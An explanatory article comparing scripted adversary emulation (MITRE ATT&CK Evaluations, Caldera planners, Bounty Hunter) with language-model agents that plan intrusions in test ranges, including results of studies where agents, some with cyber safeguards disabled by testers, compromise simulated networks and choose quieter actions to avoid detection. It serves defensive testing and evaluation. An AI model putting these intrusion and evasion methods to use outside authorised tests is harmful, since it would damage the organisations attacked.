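# Scripted adversary emulation and adaptive AI agents as attackers in intrusion tests

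## What is a scripted attacker, and what is an AI agent as attacker?

In adversary emulation, a team tests a network's defences by copying the known behaviour of a real hacking group, with permission to attack, and checking what the defenders detect. These attacks have usually been scripted, meaning that someone fixed every step before the test began. Testers can now also use an AI agent built on a large language model (a program trained on huge amounts of text that can write computer commands as well as prose). The agent receives a goal and works out the steps as it goes.

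### A small intrusion

An attacker wants to know the prices in the next bid of a fictional engineering firm with forty employees. The prices are in a server file that only the managers and the administrator can open. An employee opens a malicious attachment, which lets the attacker run programs on her workstation with her access rights. This first position is called the foothold. Her rights don't extend to the file, but the attacker looks around the network and finds that the administrator once repaired her workstation and left login credentials on it. The attacker uses them to log in to the server, a step called lateral movement, then copies the file and sends it out of the network.

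MITRE, an American not-for-profit research company, maintains a public catalogue of such behaviour called MITRE ATT&CK. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains the catalogue's three main levels using the theft of credentials. A tactic is the reason for an action, such as obtaining credentials. A technique is a way of doing this, such as extracting them from the operating system. A procedure is a specific implementation of the technique, such as running a particular program in a particular way against one part of Windows. Tactics have no set order, and an intrusion need not include them all. The bid theft passes through initial access, discovery, credential access, lateral movement, collection and exfiltration (the sending out of data).

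One technique can have many procedures. Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) point out in *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design paper, that nobody can know all of them in advance, because attackers keep changing. They also note that some detection rules detect only a single procedure, while others span a whole technique. So a product that catches credential theft done one way may miss it done another way, and a vendor's claim to "cover" a technique means little until the vendor names the procedures its product detects.

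The firm's defence starts with software on each machine. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021), a White House memorandum to US agencies, describes endpoint detection and response (EDR) as continuous monitoring and data collection on workstations, phones and servers, combined with rule-based analysis and automated response. In practice, EDR software records activity, raises alerts, and may block a program or cut a machine off from the network.

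The recorded events are telemetry, and most of them never become alerts. Strom and colleagues give the example of someone displaying a computer's network settings. Attackers do this to learn about the network, and support staff do it all the time to fix a connection. Alerting on every instance would be excessive, so it may be enough to keep the record in case an analyst needs it later. Valid accounts pose the same difficulty. In the bid theft, the attacker logs in to the server with the administrator's real credentials, and without further context that login looks like an administrator at work. A step can therefore appear in the telemetry without raising an alert, and anyone who scores a test has to decide whether that counts as detection.

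Alerts go to the security team, which in larger organisations is a security operations centre (SOC). MITRE's *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022) describes the SOC as the focal point for detecting, analysing and responding to incidents. The guide also notes that most organisations produce more data than a SOC can process, and that a SOC's effectiveness typically depends on how and when it responds. If the EDR software raises an alert at two in the morning and an analyst reads it at nine, the attacker took the bid file hours earlier. A useful definition of stealth is therefore how far an attacker gets towards its goal before defenders detect it in time to act.

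Testers try these attacks on a copy of a firm's systems because nobody would want to try them on a working firm. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency, defines a cyber range as an interactive simulation of an organisation's network, systems, tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet. Testers can attack it legally and reset it afterwards. A run is one complete attempt by one attacker in a freshly reset range.

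### The theft from a script

A scripted attacker carries out the bid theft by following a list of steps. It opens the attachment on a particular workstation, lists the neighbouring machines, extracts the administrator's credentials by a stated procedure, logs in to the server, and copies the file to a machine that stands in for the outside world. The testers place the credentials on the workstation beforehand because the extraction step depends on them.

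The attacker is scripted whether a person types these steps or a program runs them, because nothing that happens during the test changes what comes next. Step two produces a list of machines, and step three comes next regardless of what is on the list. If someone has cleared the credentials off the workstation, step three fails and the script has no other way to reach the server.

MITRE has written many such scripts. Its ATT&CK Evaluations programme (MITRE Evaluations for short) runs an emulated attack against commercial security products and publishes what each one detected. The programme's public library holds the emulation plans from past rounds. Each plan emulates a named attacker group from initial access to exfiltration and gives step-by-step procedures in two versions, one for people to follow and one for software to run.

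### The theft by an AI agent

The AI agent starts from the same workstation. Its instructions contain the goal, which is to obtain the bid file, and no steps.

An agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that supplies the model's tools, memory, instructions and limits. The model itself only produces text. When that text contains a command, the scaffold runs the command in the range and adds the output to the model's next input, and the model then chooses its next action. This loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up, or hits a limit on time or money.

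The first turns of the loop may look like the script, since listing the neighbouring machines is a sensible way to begin. But if the administrator's credentials are missing this time, the agent reads an empty result and tries something else. It might search the folders the employee is allowed to open and find last week's backup of the bid on a poorly protected machine, without ever accessing the server. The people who built the range may not have known that the backup gave attackers another way to get the bid.

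Mamun, Gaber and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Adversary*, built this loop from separate components and ran it in an isolated Windows network. In their basic set-up, the attacker has a low-privilege foothold on a workstation and tries to reach a protected resource elsewhere. One language model, the planner, starts with the objective and a store of permitted facts, such as the foothold and the network's naming conventions. It divides the objective into tasks, each with its own success criterion. A second component executes the actions for a task and returns the outputs and errors. Another language model, the judge, compares that record with the criterion and decides whether it was met, giving a reason. The planner stores the confirmed facts, then moves on to the next task, retries the current one with a different procedure, or ends the run.

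The judge is a weak point in this design because it runs on the same model as the planner, and the two could share blind spots. Mamun and colleagues checked every verdict by hand for the runs in which the agent followed an expert's plan. They do not report doing so for the runs in which the agent had more freedom, where a wrong verdict would be hardest to spot. Any test of an agent needs a reliable ground truth, meaning a record of what the attacker did.

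The agents in that study often failed because of badly formed commands, an unstable test environment and mishandled credentials. They completed more tasks when they had an expert's plan. Those failures are a poor guide to how the strongest models of late 2026 perform. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, broke into a hardened range in every completed run, using routes that the designers had not planted.

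Other papers distinguish scripts from agents in much the same way. *COHORT* (2026), a paper on hardening networks by replaying attacks, applies the distinction to defensive software, where scripted agents execute a fixed sequence with no reasoning at run time, while agents built on language models generate and critique their actions as they work. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of agents in security, applies it to attackers. It describes static attack scripts as brittle and easy for modern EDR to detect, and agents as able to adapt and to link several weaknesses into one attack path.

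AI agents are not necessarily stealthier than scripts. Adaptability helps an attacker get past obstacles, but it may also make the attacker noisier. An agent that tries ten approaches before one works leaves ten sets of traces in the telemetry, while a script that fits its test range leaves one. Experiments are needed to determine which effect is larger.

### Subject and instrument

A test with a scripted attacker and a test with an AI agent as the attacker usually measure opposite things, though they can look identical. Both have a range, an intruder, EDR software and perhaps a security team.

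ATT&CK came out of work on measuring defences. Strom and colleagues trace it to FMX, a research environment that MITRE established in 2010 inside a live part of its own corporate network. One team imitated documented attackers to produce behaviour worth detecting, and another hunted for them in the telemetry. MITRE judged success mainly by how well the defenders detected known adversary behaviour, and did not grade the attackers' skill at intrusion. To measure detection, both teams needed a common vocabulary, so MITRE drew up the first version of the catalogue in 2013 and released it to the public in 2015, with 96 techniques under nine tactics.

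MITRE Evaluations brought this arrangement to commercial products. MITRE launched the programme because differences in test methods made results hard to compare. Vendors volunteer their products, and past rounds have imitated groups that analysts call APT3, APT29 and FIN7. The round released in December 2025 again assessed security products and included the programme's first emulated attack on cloud systems (MITRE, 2025). *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations*, a page from MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE foundation that formerly ran the programme, calls the evaluations measurable and repeatable and explains that they produce no scores or rankings.

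A product test uses a scripted attack to measure the defence, much as a cook checks a kitchen scale with a one-kilogram weight. If the dial shows 900 grams, the fault lies with the scale, because the cook already knows the weight. A test of AI capability measures the attacker instead, as a cook uses a trusted scale to weigh flour. Mamun and colleagues, for example, treat their benchmark as a proxy for an agent's real attack skill.

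When a test measures an agent's capability, the defence is the measuring instrument and has to meet requirements that don't apply when it is the product being tested. It has to stay the same from one run to the next, which is difficult with commercial EDR because a vendor can change the detection rules overnight. Testers also have to know how good it is. If an agent crosses a range without raising an alert, the agent may be stealthy, or the EDR software may be badly configured. A weak defence is a finding in a product test, but in a capability test it makes the agent look more capable than it is.

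Strom and colleagues also distinguish adversary emulation from red teaming, an older kind of exercise. Adversary emulation copies a known group to verify that an organisation can detect or stop it at each stage. In red teaming, the attackers work without intelligence on any known group and try to reach an objective undetected. An agent with a goal and no plan resembles a red team. But a red team exercise still assesses the organisation, by showing what a successful breach would do to it, whereas a capability test assesses the intruder.

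A report on the intruder needs a baseline, which is the result another attacker gets under the same conditions. If an agent works in the firm's network for forty minutes before the security team cuts it off, whether that is impressive depends on how long another attacker would have lasted against the same defence. MITRE's published plans are an obvious candidate for the baseline because they are modelled on real groups and anyone can run them. But they were designed as a known attack for testing defences, and an AI agent differs from a script in four ways that complicate the comparison.

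A script follows the same route to the bid file in every run, while an agent may reach it through the server in one run and through the forgotten backup in the next.

Nobody can know in advance which techniques and procedures the agent will use, so product testers have no list of steps to mark detections against until the run is over.

An AI agent reads the results of its own actions. If they show that defenders have blocked a program or disabled an account, the agent can change the rest of its attack in response.

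Finally, runs are hard to repeat. Small differences in the model's choices or the network's responses add up over many turns of the loop, so a second run from the same starting point may become a different attack.

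## How does a MITRE emulation plan work, and what does a fixed script make possible?

A MITRE emulation plan is a list of actions, based on published reports about a hacking group, that testers can repeat unchanged against different security products. Most of what MITRE Evaluations can measure depends on that repetition.

### From intelligence reports to a list of steps

The first step in writing a plan is to choose an attacker group to emulate. In *Becoming a Dark Knight*, a conference talk about their work at MITRE, Self and Esprit (2023) say that a suitable group needs enough recent reporting on it, behaviour that suits the aims of the test, and methods varied enough to fill several plans. A plan therefore can't be based on a group that no investigator has detected and described.

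Analysts then collect threat intelligence, which here means security companies' published reports on real intrusions. They look for code, file paths and details of how the malware contacts its operators, how the attackers moved through the network and what they did at the end. Self and Esprit's example plan emulates Blind Eagle, a group with targets in Colombia, Ecuador, Chile and Spain. Each of the plan's five steps has a one-sentence story, a list of the software it needs and the reports that support it.

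The developers have to fill gaps in the reports. According to two reports, Blind Eagle runs its code inside a legitimate program, but the developers needed to know exactly how. They worked through decompiled code and found that the group's method differs from the common one in several details. If they had copied the common method, they would have tested products against a procedure different from Blind Eagle's. If the reports leave a question open, the team considers a substitute. It checks whether ATT&CK includes the behaviour, what the group did in other campaigns and which open-source tools the group uses. The intelligence analysts make the final decision.

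MITRE arranges the techniques in a logical order, since most actions need something that an earlier one produced. According to MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview*, the plans carry out some techniques by more than one procedure because real attackers do too. The finished plan consists of steps (stages of the intrusion) and substeps (single actions that usually correspond to one technique each). Cynet, a vendor that takes part in the evaluations, counts 19 steps and 143 substeps in the 2023 round.

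### One substep from the 2025 round

The 2025 round copied Scattered Spider, a criminal group that relies heavily on deceiving employees, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese state-sponsored espionage group. The Mustang Panda attacks targeted Windows machines. The Scattered Spider attack, the programme's first in the cloud, began in an office network and moved into systems hosted by Amazon Web Services. *Infrastructure for ATT&CK Evaluations*, published by MITRE, lists fourteen virtual machines in the network for the detection tests, three of them in the cloud. MITRE lists eleven participating vendors for the round.

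In MITRE's *Scenario Overview*, the Scattered Spider attack has seven steps. An employee enters a password on a fake login page, and the attackers use the stolen session to get into the company's systems. They explore the network and then the cloud account, where they create their own user and machine. They collect stored credentials, install remote-control software on several computers, and copy the company's data to cloud storage they control.

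The attackers do much of the copying with AirByte, a program the company itself runs to move data between systems. This is risky because staff may receive an email when someone changes AirByte's settings. Sophos' *Game of clones* (2025), one vendor's account of the round, traces the attackers' solution to public intelligence showing that the real group anticipated such emails and used mailbox rules to suppress them. MITRE made this a substep of step three, in which the attackers open the employee's mailbox and create a rule that deletes any message mentioning AirByte.

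One table row in MITRE's *Scattered Spider Scenario* lists what testers need to know about one attack step, the creation of an inbox rule. It gives the tactic (defence evasion), the technique (email hiding rules), the mail server, the user account, the number of the supporting intelligence report and a detection criterion. The criterion is that this user created an inbox rule with a delete action and a filter for AirByte. Testers can then look for that event in each product's output.

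They also grade how fully a product identified the event. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the scale that MITRE used in 2022. A product would get "none" if it had no record of the new mailbox rule and "telemetry" if it only recorded the rule. It would get "general" for flagging the rule as malicious without further explanation, "tactic" for adding that someone was trying to avoid detection, and "technique" for identifying an email hiding rule. MITRE also marks detections that came late or needed a change of settings.

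The script covers the victim's actions as well as the attacker's. A tester plays the employee, opens the phishing email and types in the password. Scattered Spider also phones people to obtain login codes, but nobody makes that call in the test. The plan marks it as "whitecarded", a term used in exercises for an event whose outcome the organisers assume. That is sensible when testing security software, but it leaves out one of the group's main skills.

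### Why the script has to finish

Cynet describes a four-day schedule for testing a product. The testers spend the first two days on detection. On the third, they change settings and repeat what the product missed, and on the fourth they test whether it can block attacks. MITRE then processes the results, receives feedback and publishes.

On the detection days, MITRE doesn't let EDR software block the attack, as it normally would try to do. In the bid theft, for example, blocking the extraction of the administrator's credentials would protect the firm, but the script couldn't continue. The testers would never learn whether the product would have detected the login to the server or the copying of the file. A product that blocked early would have a much shorter record than one that blocked nothing, so nobody could compare the two.

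Red Canary, a company that monitors networks for its customers, describes the same arrangement in MITRE's 2022 round for managed services. The round was designed to let the attack run unhindered because it was testing detection.

In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attacker against Microsoft's commercial EDR software with its automated response left on. Alerts from earlier runs accumulated until the software rated the lab machines as high risk. It then isolated machines, restricted accounts and stopped the attacker's actions before they could produce telemetry. Several consecutive runs produced almost no data, and the researchers had to start clearing old alerts between runs.

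MITRE tests blocking separately, and in 2025 it did so on a second, isolated network of twelve virtual machines. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, an analyst firm's review of the round, lists seven protection tests, each built around one part of an attack. Because the attack is split up, a product that blocks one part is still tested on the others. MITRE also examined how much the attacker had achieved before the block, such as whether it had already stolen credentials. One of the seven tests contained only harmless activity, and products from three vendors (Cybereason, Cynet and Sophos) blocked some of it.

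Forrester reports that MITRE dropped another of the seven tests because it was too difficult to distinguish legitimate administration from malicious actions. In this test, described in MITRE's *Protections Test 2 Scenario*, the attacker uses a stolen session to enter the company's single sign-on system, through which staff reach many applications with one login. The attacker then connects a second identity provider, a service that confirms who a user is. Because the attacker controls this service, the attacker can log in as an administrator. The real Scattered Spider does this, according to MITRE's *Domain or Tenant Policy Modification* (2020), an entry in the ATT&CK catalogue. But genuine administrators also connect identity providers, for instance after a merger.

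The testers in that test knew that an attacker had made the change because they had made it themselves, and every fixed script gives testers the same certainty. A product has only the telemetry, where the change may look as innocent as the administrator's login in the bid theft, so a product that blocks the change isn't clearly better than one that allows it.

### What the fixed steps make measurable

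When every product faces the same actions, differences in the results can't come from the attack. Forrester reports that in 2025, CrowdStrike, Cybereason and ESET generated only a handful of detections per scenario, while Sophos and Trend Micro generated hundreds. It attributes the gap largely to how well the products combine related alerts into single cases. That explanation would be much weaker if each vendor had faced a different attack, because some attacks trigger more detections than others. The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled, because vendors entered different combinations of tools. Trend Micro, for example, entered endpoint, network and cloud tools.

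A fixed script also has a known number of actions, so testers can calculate what share of them a product detected. CrowdStrike claimed 100 per cent coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round, which imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7. Shen and colleagues instead counted the 174 substeps and found that CrowdStrike's product missed 22. It recorded the other 152 but raised no alarm for 88 of them. Anyone can check these counts because MITRE publishes the results for each substep.

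With a fixed script, evaluators can trace a missed detection to a particular action. In the same round, AhnLab's product raised alarms on some file downloads made with PowerShell, a Windows tool for running commands, but had no record of others from the same address. Since the script guarantees that each download took place, the missing records point to a gap in the product, and AhnLab can investigate those specific downloads.

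### What Shen and colleagues calculated

Shen and colleagues analysed four rounds of evaluations held between 2018 and 2022, covering 37 vendors and about 16,400 detection results. They wanted to know how well products detect individual actions and whether products can link those actions into one attack.

Two simple ratios measure how well a product detects individual actions. Visibility is the share of all substeps that the product recorded. Analytic coverage is the share of those recorded substeps for which it gave more than telemetry, such as an alert. If a script has 100 substeps and a product records 80 of them, 60 with an alert, its visibility is 80 per cent and its analytic coverage is 60/80, or 75 per cent.

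A third measure, confidence, rewards detail. A recorded substep earns four points for a technique-level detection, three for tactic, two for general and one for telemetry, and the total is divided by the maximum possible:

confidence = (4 × technique + 3 × tactic + 2 × general + 1 × telemetry) / (4 × recorded substeps)

If 40 of the 80 recorded substeps are at technique level, 10 at tactic, 10 at general and 20 at telemetry, the score is 230/320, or about 72 per cent. Shen and colleagues chose the weights by intuition, so small differences in this score mean little.

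The products' average analytic coverage across techniques rose from 69.8 per cent in the 2020 round to 85.5 per cent in 2022. The products still had trouble with actions that resemble ordinary work, such as encrypting communication or compressing files before sending them.

To study links between actions, the researchers drew a graph of each attack in the 2022 round, with substeps as the points. They joined two substeps with a line if a process created in one carried out the other, or if one read a file the other had written. For each product, they kept only the substeps it had recorded and counted the connected pieces that remained. The attack involved six machines, so a complete record has six pieces, or five for a product that doesn't run on Linux. Of the 30 products, 25 had a fully connected record. Rapid7's record broke into 13 pieces.

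A connected record shows that a product collected the evidence needed to link the actions, but not that the product linked them. In one protection test, 19 of 22 products had blocked the attack by the time its malicious purpose was plain. The other three blocked it later or not at all, although their records contained the connected chain.

Shen and colleagues also examined a series of actions that MITRE ran as a continuous chain on one machine in the detection test but split into four separate protection tests. Of the 22 products, 16 blocked the first part, 12 the second, 15 the third and 20 the fourth, while 21 blocked each of the two longer attacks that the researchers examined in detail. The second part consisted of two actions, both of which copied system data much as an administrator might. The researchers conclude that single actions seldom provide enough evidence for a product to respond,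 and that good defence depends on linking them.

The conclusion is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because nobody ran the four parts as one chain with blocking on. The researchers note that the three parts with low blocking rates used stealthier methods, and products blocked the fourth part almost as often as the longer attacks. The drop may come partly from splitting the chain and partly from the choice of actions.

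The analysis was only possible because the steps were fixed. The researchers could work out the causal links in an attack once and apply the same graph to 30 products. If each product had faced a different attack, they would have needed 30 graphs, and the number of broken pieces would have depended on the shape of each attack as well as the quality of each product.

The published data had no false-positive counts, exact response times or raw telemetry. Later rounds have filled part of this gap. Forrester's *Don’t Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* explains that the 2024 round added harmless background activity, tracked false positives and counted the alerts in each scenario. As a result, a product that raises an alert about everything no longer looks good.

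### What the script leaves out

Because the script does not change in response to the defenders, a protection test shows only where this particular attack stopped. A real intruder might look for another way in. The FBI (2023) and other agencies warn in an advisory, since updated, that Scattered Spider often changes its methods to avoid detection. The share of tests in which a product blocked the script is therefore a poor estimate of how often the product would stop the group.

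The results also apply only to the procedures that MITRE chose. Shen and colleagues report that every product recorded the technique of archiving data before theft in the 2020 round, but only one of 30 did in 2022. Because the products had improved overall between the two rounds, the researchers attribute the drop to a change in how the technique was carried out. They conclude that a technique is too broad a unit for measuring detection. MITRE varies its procedures, which helps, but a plan can include only a few of the possible variations.

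The choice of procedures affects how stealthy the scripted attacker is. MITRE's *Scattered Spider* (2025) acknowledges that the team designed its scenario around the tools, resources and intelligence available at the time. Sophos judged the 2025 attacks highly realistic but noted some departures from realism. In one part of the Mustang Panda emulation, the attacker used standard utilities to collect and send out files. The malware has its own functions for this, which would probably have been harder to detect. Sophos reports that its product detected all 28 substeps of the Mustang Panda scenario, but whether it would have detected the malware's own functions is unknown because the script didn't include them.

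## What lies between a fixed script and a free agent?

Every test attack involves choices about the goal, the order of the steps, the technique for each step and the exact procedure. In a MITRE emulation plan, people make all these choices before the test. The AI agent in the bid theft receives only the goal and can revise everything else after each command. Many systems fall between these extremes. In some, a program chooses the order of the steps, but people wrote the procedures. In others, a language model writes every command but follows an expert's list of tasks.

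### How Caldera plans an attack

Caldera is MITRE's open-source platform for automating attacks in test networks. A central server sends instructions to implants, which are small programs on the compromised machines. Caldera's term for these implants is "agents", but they contain no language model.

Each action in Caldera's library is a command with blanks, as Alford, Lawrence and Kouremetis (2022) explain in *CALDERA*. An action's preconditions are the facts Caldera needs before it can run the command, and its effects are the facts Caldera extracts from the output. In the bid theft, logging in to another machine requires the machine's name and working credentials. Caldera gets the name by listing the neighbouring machines and the credentials by searching the workstation. It can then fill in the blanks and log in.

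An operator selects a set of actions and a planner, the component that decides which available action comes next. The simplest planners are close to scripts. According to Caldera's *How to Build Planners*, the default planner issues available actions in batches, and another issues them one at a time in a set order. A planner can also move between stages. In the documentation's example, the planner tries to gain administrator rights. If it succeeds, it secures its position on the machine, and if it fails, it collects data immediately in case it loses access. A person wrote both branches in advance, but which one runs depends on the network.

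MITRE's early planners had more freedom. In 2016, Andy Applebaum and colleagues built one that worked towards goals. *Automated Adversary Emulation* (2018), by Miller, Alford and colleagues including Applebaum, explains why such a planner can't write the whole attack in advance. It distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. An attempt to exploit a software flaw either works or fails, so a planner can prepare for both outcomes. But extracting credentials may reveal any number of accounts, including some the attacker has never heard of. A complete plan would have to name each account and the machines it gives access to, which the attacker can't do for accounts it doesn't know exist. Miller and colleagues call this unbounded uncertainty.

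They also state the argument formally. Let P be the set of all relevant statements about the network, I the starting state and G the goal. A complete plan is a sequence of actions that leads from I to G, and a planner needs P to find one. At time i, the attacker knows only some of these statements, F<sub>i</sub> ⊆ P, and has to act to discover more. The planner's task is therefore to choose a good next action.

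This argument applies to an attacker that enters a network its developers have never seen. It doesn't count against MITRE's scripts, because the people who write them also build the test network and know what the credential extraction will produce.

Miller and colleagues' solution was to plan again after every action. The planner lists the actions whose preconditions hold, builds possible plans from them and scores each plan. It executes only the first action of the best plan, reads the result and starts again. The score is the sum of the rewards that the operator has assigned to the actions, each divided by its position in the plan:

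S(p) = R(a<sub>1</sub>)/1 + R(a<sub>2</sub>)/2 + … + R(a<sub>n</sub>)/n

Suppose copying the bid file is worth 100 and every other action is worth 1. A plan that lists machines, extracts credentials, logs in to the server and copies the file scores 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 100/4, or about 27. If the attacker could instead find the forgotten backup and copy the file from there, the shorter plan would score 1 + 100/2 = 51, so the planner would start by looking for the backup.

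This kind of planning requires a full description of every action's preconditions and effects. By 2022, MITRE was adding actions faster than it could describe them, and Alford and colleagues report that Caldera's included planners had gone back to fixed priorities and stages. The later Look-Ahead Planner brought rewards back. It adds an action's own reward to the best discounted reward that could follow:

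f(a, d) = r<sub>a</sub> × g<sup>d</sup> + max f(following action, d + 1)

Here d is the number of steps ahead and g is the discount factor. Suppose sending out a sensitive folder is worth 1,000, other actions are worth 1 and g is 0.4. Compressing the folder scores 1 + 0.4 × 1,000 = 401, and finding it scores about 161. The planner still begins by finding the folder, because it can't compress a folder without knowing where it is.

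Planners that choose actions by reward can produce absurd attacks. *Locked abilities and manual reward updates*, from the documentation of the rival planner Bounty Hunter, describes a case where the Look-Ahead Planner creates an empty folder, compresses it and sends it out before it searches for files, because that is the shortest path to the reward.

The library of actions also limits what any planner can do. For *An Empirical Study of Automated Adversary Emulators*, Holm and Helgeson (2026) ran 283 six-hour tests of four tools in a range with 56 machines. Caldera's batch planner compromised 7 per cent of the machines on average, while their own tool, Lore, compromised 97 per cent. Caldera succeeded only when it started with administrator rights over the Windows workstations, partly because it had no actions for several common ways of using stolen credentials. The comparison favours Lore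 because its developers had already used it in similar networks. But they attribute its success mainly to the rules that made the necessary actions available, and much less to the trained models that ranked those actions.

### Adding chance with Bounty Hunter

Caldera's planners tend to repeat the same attack when testers rerun a scenario. That helps in product tests, but in training exercises defenders may recognise the attacker, as lolcads' *Cyber Adversary Emulation* (2024) points out. *Bounty Hunter* (Hackländer-Jansen, Uetz and Henze, 2026) describes a Caldera planner that can choose its actions at random, weighted towards those with a higher future reward. Testers can set a seed, a number that makes the random choices repeatable.

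In the main experiment, Bounty Hunter had to take control of a small Windows network. It received a range of network addresses and a library of more than 1,700 actions, but no attack plan. When a search for an administrator's password failed, the planner chose another action that could obtain the password, and the attack reached its goal. The researchers had added 22 actions to the library based on one of MITRE's APT29 plans, including those needed to reach the goal, so the experiment shows that the planner can assemble a known attack from its parts.

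With random choice switched on, 1,000 runs produced 999 different sequences of 4 to 57 actions. Raising the goal's reward from 1,000 to 10,000 cut the number of different sequences to 628 and the average length from about 16 actions to 5. These counts overstate the real variety. Of the route's four main actions, only one had an alternative and only two could swap places, so most of the differences must have come from unrelated actions along the way.

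Bounty Hunter also has a stealth setting, which multiplies an action's future reward by a power of its detectability rating. The researchers based the ratings on the logs and alerts each action generated in a test environment. With the setting at −1, the planner chose the quieter of two ways to collect information about the network, and at +1 it chose the noisier one. They didn't test whether defenders were less likely to detect the quieter attack. Antivirus software was off because it blocks Caldera's standard implants.

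### A language model as scriptwriter

A language model can also write the script before the attack begins. *Fully Automated End-to-End Adversary Emulation from MITRE ATT&CK Based Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns reports on real intrusions into Caldera attacks. The model extracts the attackers' aims and methods from a report, combines them with an operator's description of the test network, and writes commands in a suitable order for Caldera to run. If a command fails, the system classifies the error as bad syntax, an unmet requirement, a missing resource or a timeout, and the model tries up to three times to fix it.

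The researchers ran each of four models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast) five times on each of 11 reports from South Korea's internet security agency. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best overall, with an average of 27 actions per attack. About 70 per cent of its actions ran successfully at first and 84 per cent after repairs. Writing and repairing an attack took just over three minutes and cost $0.35.

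The attacks followed the reports less closely than these success rates might suggest. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reproduced only 52 per cent of the techniques in the reports, although some of the missing ones had been merged into other steps. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest execution rate, 88 per cent, but its attacks were about half as long. Some repairs also make the success rate less meaningful. In one of the researchers' examples, the repair replaces a failed information-gathering command with fallback output, which could count as a success even if the attacker learns nothing. The researchers disabled the security software, as with Bounty Hunter.

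### Three degrees of autonomy in one test

Mamun and colleagues varied how much freedom a language model had within a single system, the planner–executor–judge loop described earlier. Both of their scenarios involve lateral movement. In scenario 1, the attacker controls a workstation where an administrator is logged in, and it must read a protected file on another machine. The expert's plan has nine tasks. In the last two, the attacker removes its tools and switches the machine's security monitoring back on. Scenario 2 has ten tasks and requires several moves between machines. The attacker recovers a password from an archive, reuses it on an intermediate workstation, and gets from there to the server that controls the network's accounts.

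With an expert plan, the model receives the tasks, their order and the success criteria, but writes the commands itself. With its own plan, the model divides the goal into tasks and sets the success criteria. Under full autonomy, it receives the goal and what is visible from the foothold. It must first explore the network and map its machines, accounts and credentials.

The table shows how many tasks each model completed out of the number on its list.

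| Model | Scenario 1: expert plan | Own plan | Full autonomy | Scenario 2: expert plan | Own plan | Full autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9/9 | 10/20 | 16/20 | 6/10 | 4/20 | 10/20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9/9 | 19/20 | 5/20 | 6/10 | 8/20 | 7/20 |
| GPT-5.1 | 9/9 | 6/13 | 2/10 | 5/10 | 2/15 | 3/16 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 3/9 | 5/9 | 4/11 | 4/10 | 2/11 | 3/11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 1/9 | 2/10 | – | – | – | – |

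Mamun and colleagues conclude that expert plans worked best. In scenario 2, these plans produced the highest completion rate for all four models. In scenario 1, three models finished the expert's plan, but Gemini and DeepSeek completed a larger share of their own lists. The expert plans also saved effort. With one, Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished scenario 1 in 17 minutes, but under full autonomy it ran for 199 minutes and used about ten times as much text.

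These figures come from the best of several runs, so they overstate typical performance. The shares of tasks completed are also hard to compare, because a model that writes its own list can fill it with easy tasks. Under full autonomy, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 16 of its 20 tasks in scenario 1 but never got the file. Claude Opus 4.5, working from its own plan, failed to extract the administrator's credentials but got the file by another route. A tester who marked that run against the expert's list would have recorded a failure at the credential step, even though the attack succeeded.

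Many failures came from poor state tracking, in which the agent kept an inaccurate record of what the attack had achieved. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent 29 minutes searching for credentials and found none. The judge marked the task as unmet, but the agent continued as if it had administrator access and tried an old password on a new machine. The password didn't work, and the run ended short of the goal. In a fully autonomous run, the same model tried 15 times to obtain the administrator's credentials, and the judge never saw evidence of success.

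Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle*, later asked five language models to diagnose the best runs. The judges were told not to count a new tool or different wording as meaningful adaptation if the agent kept the assumption that had failed. For four of the tested models in scenario 1, the judges found no meaningful adaptation in 5 of 20 assessments with the expert plan, 15 of 20 with the model's own plan, and 20 of 20 under full autonomy. Each set of 20 covers only four runs, so the trend is weak evidence about autonomy in general, but these agents often made no useful change even though they were free to change course.

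The follow-up covers the same generation of models. Given AISI's result with the two GPT-6 models, the low completion rates probably no longer apply to the strongest models. It is unclear whether those models would still benefit from an expert plan, and a plan might even hold them back if it rules out a better route.

### What each freedom costs

The table below places these systems on a scale. Testers can restrict an AI agent in other ways, such as by giving it the profile of a threat group to imitate.

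| Attacker | Goal | Order of steps | Technique | Exact procedure | Can choices change during a run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE emulation plan | MITRE | MITRE | MITRE | MITRE | No |
| Caldera, batch planner | Operator | Set rules | Operator's selection | Library | Only as new facts unlock actions |
| Caldera, Look-Ahead Planner | Operator, through rewards | Planner | Planner | Library | Yes, within the library |
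| Bounty Hunter, random choice | Operator | Planner and chance | Planner and chance | Library | Yes, within the library |
| Choi and colleagues | Threat report | Language model, in advance | Report and language model | Language model, in advance | Only to repair failed commands |
| Mamun and colleagues, expert plan | Expert | Expert | Mostly expert | Language model | Yes, mainly the procedure |
| Mamun and colleagues, own plan or full autonomy | Researchers | Language model | Language model | Language model | Yes |

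Testers lose little control by letting a planner choose the order of actions if the defence only records them. A planner that makes no random choices should produce the same attack whenever the range responds in the same way. But if a security product blocks an action, the planner may choose another, and two products in the same test then face different attacks.

When an attacker chooses actions at random, a single run is a poor guide to how it usually behaves, so testers need many runs. Fixing the random seed repeats the same random draws, but the attack can still change if a machine responds differently.

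An attack that a language model writes in advance can be as repeatable as MITRE's, provided that testers save the final version and reuse it. But they lose control over its content, so someone has to check that the attack still resembles the group in the report, which uses up some of the time that automation saved.

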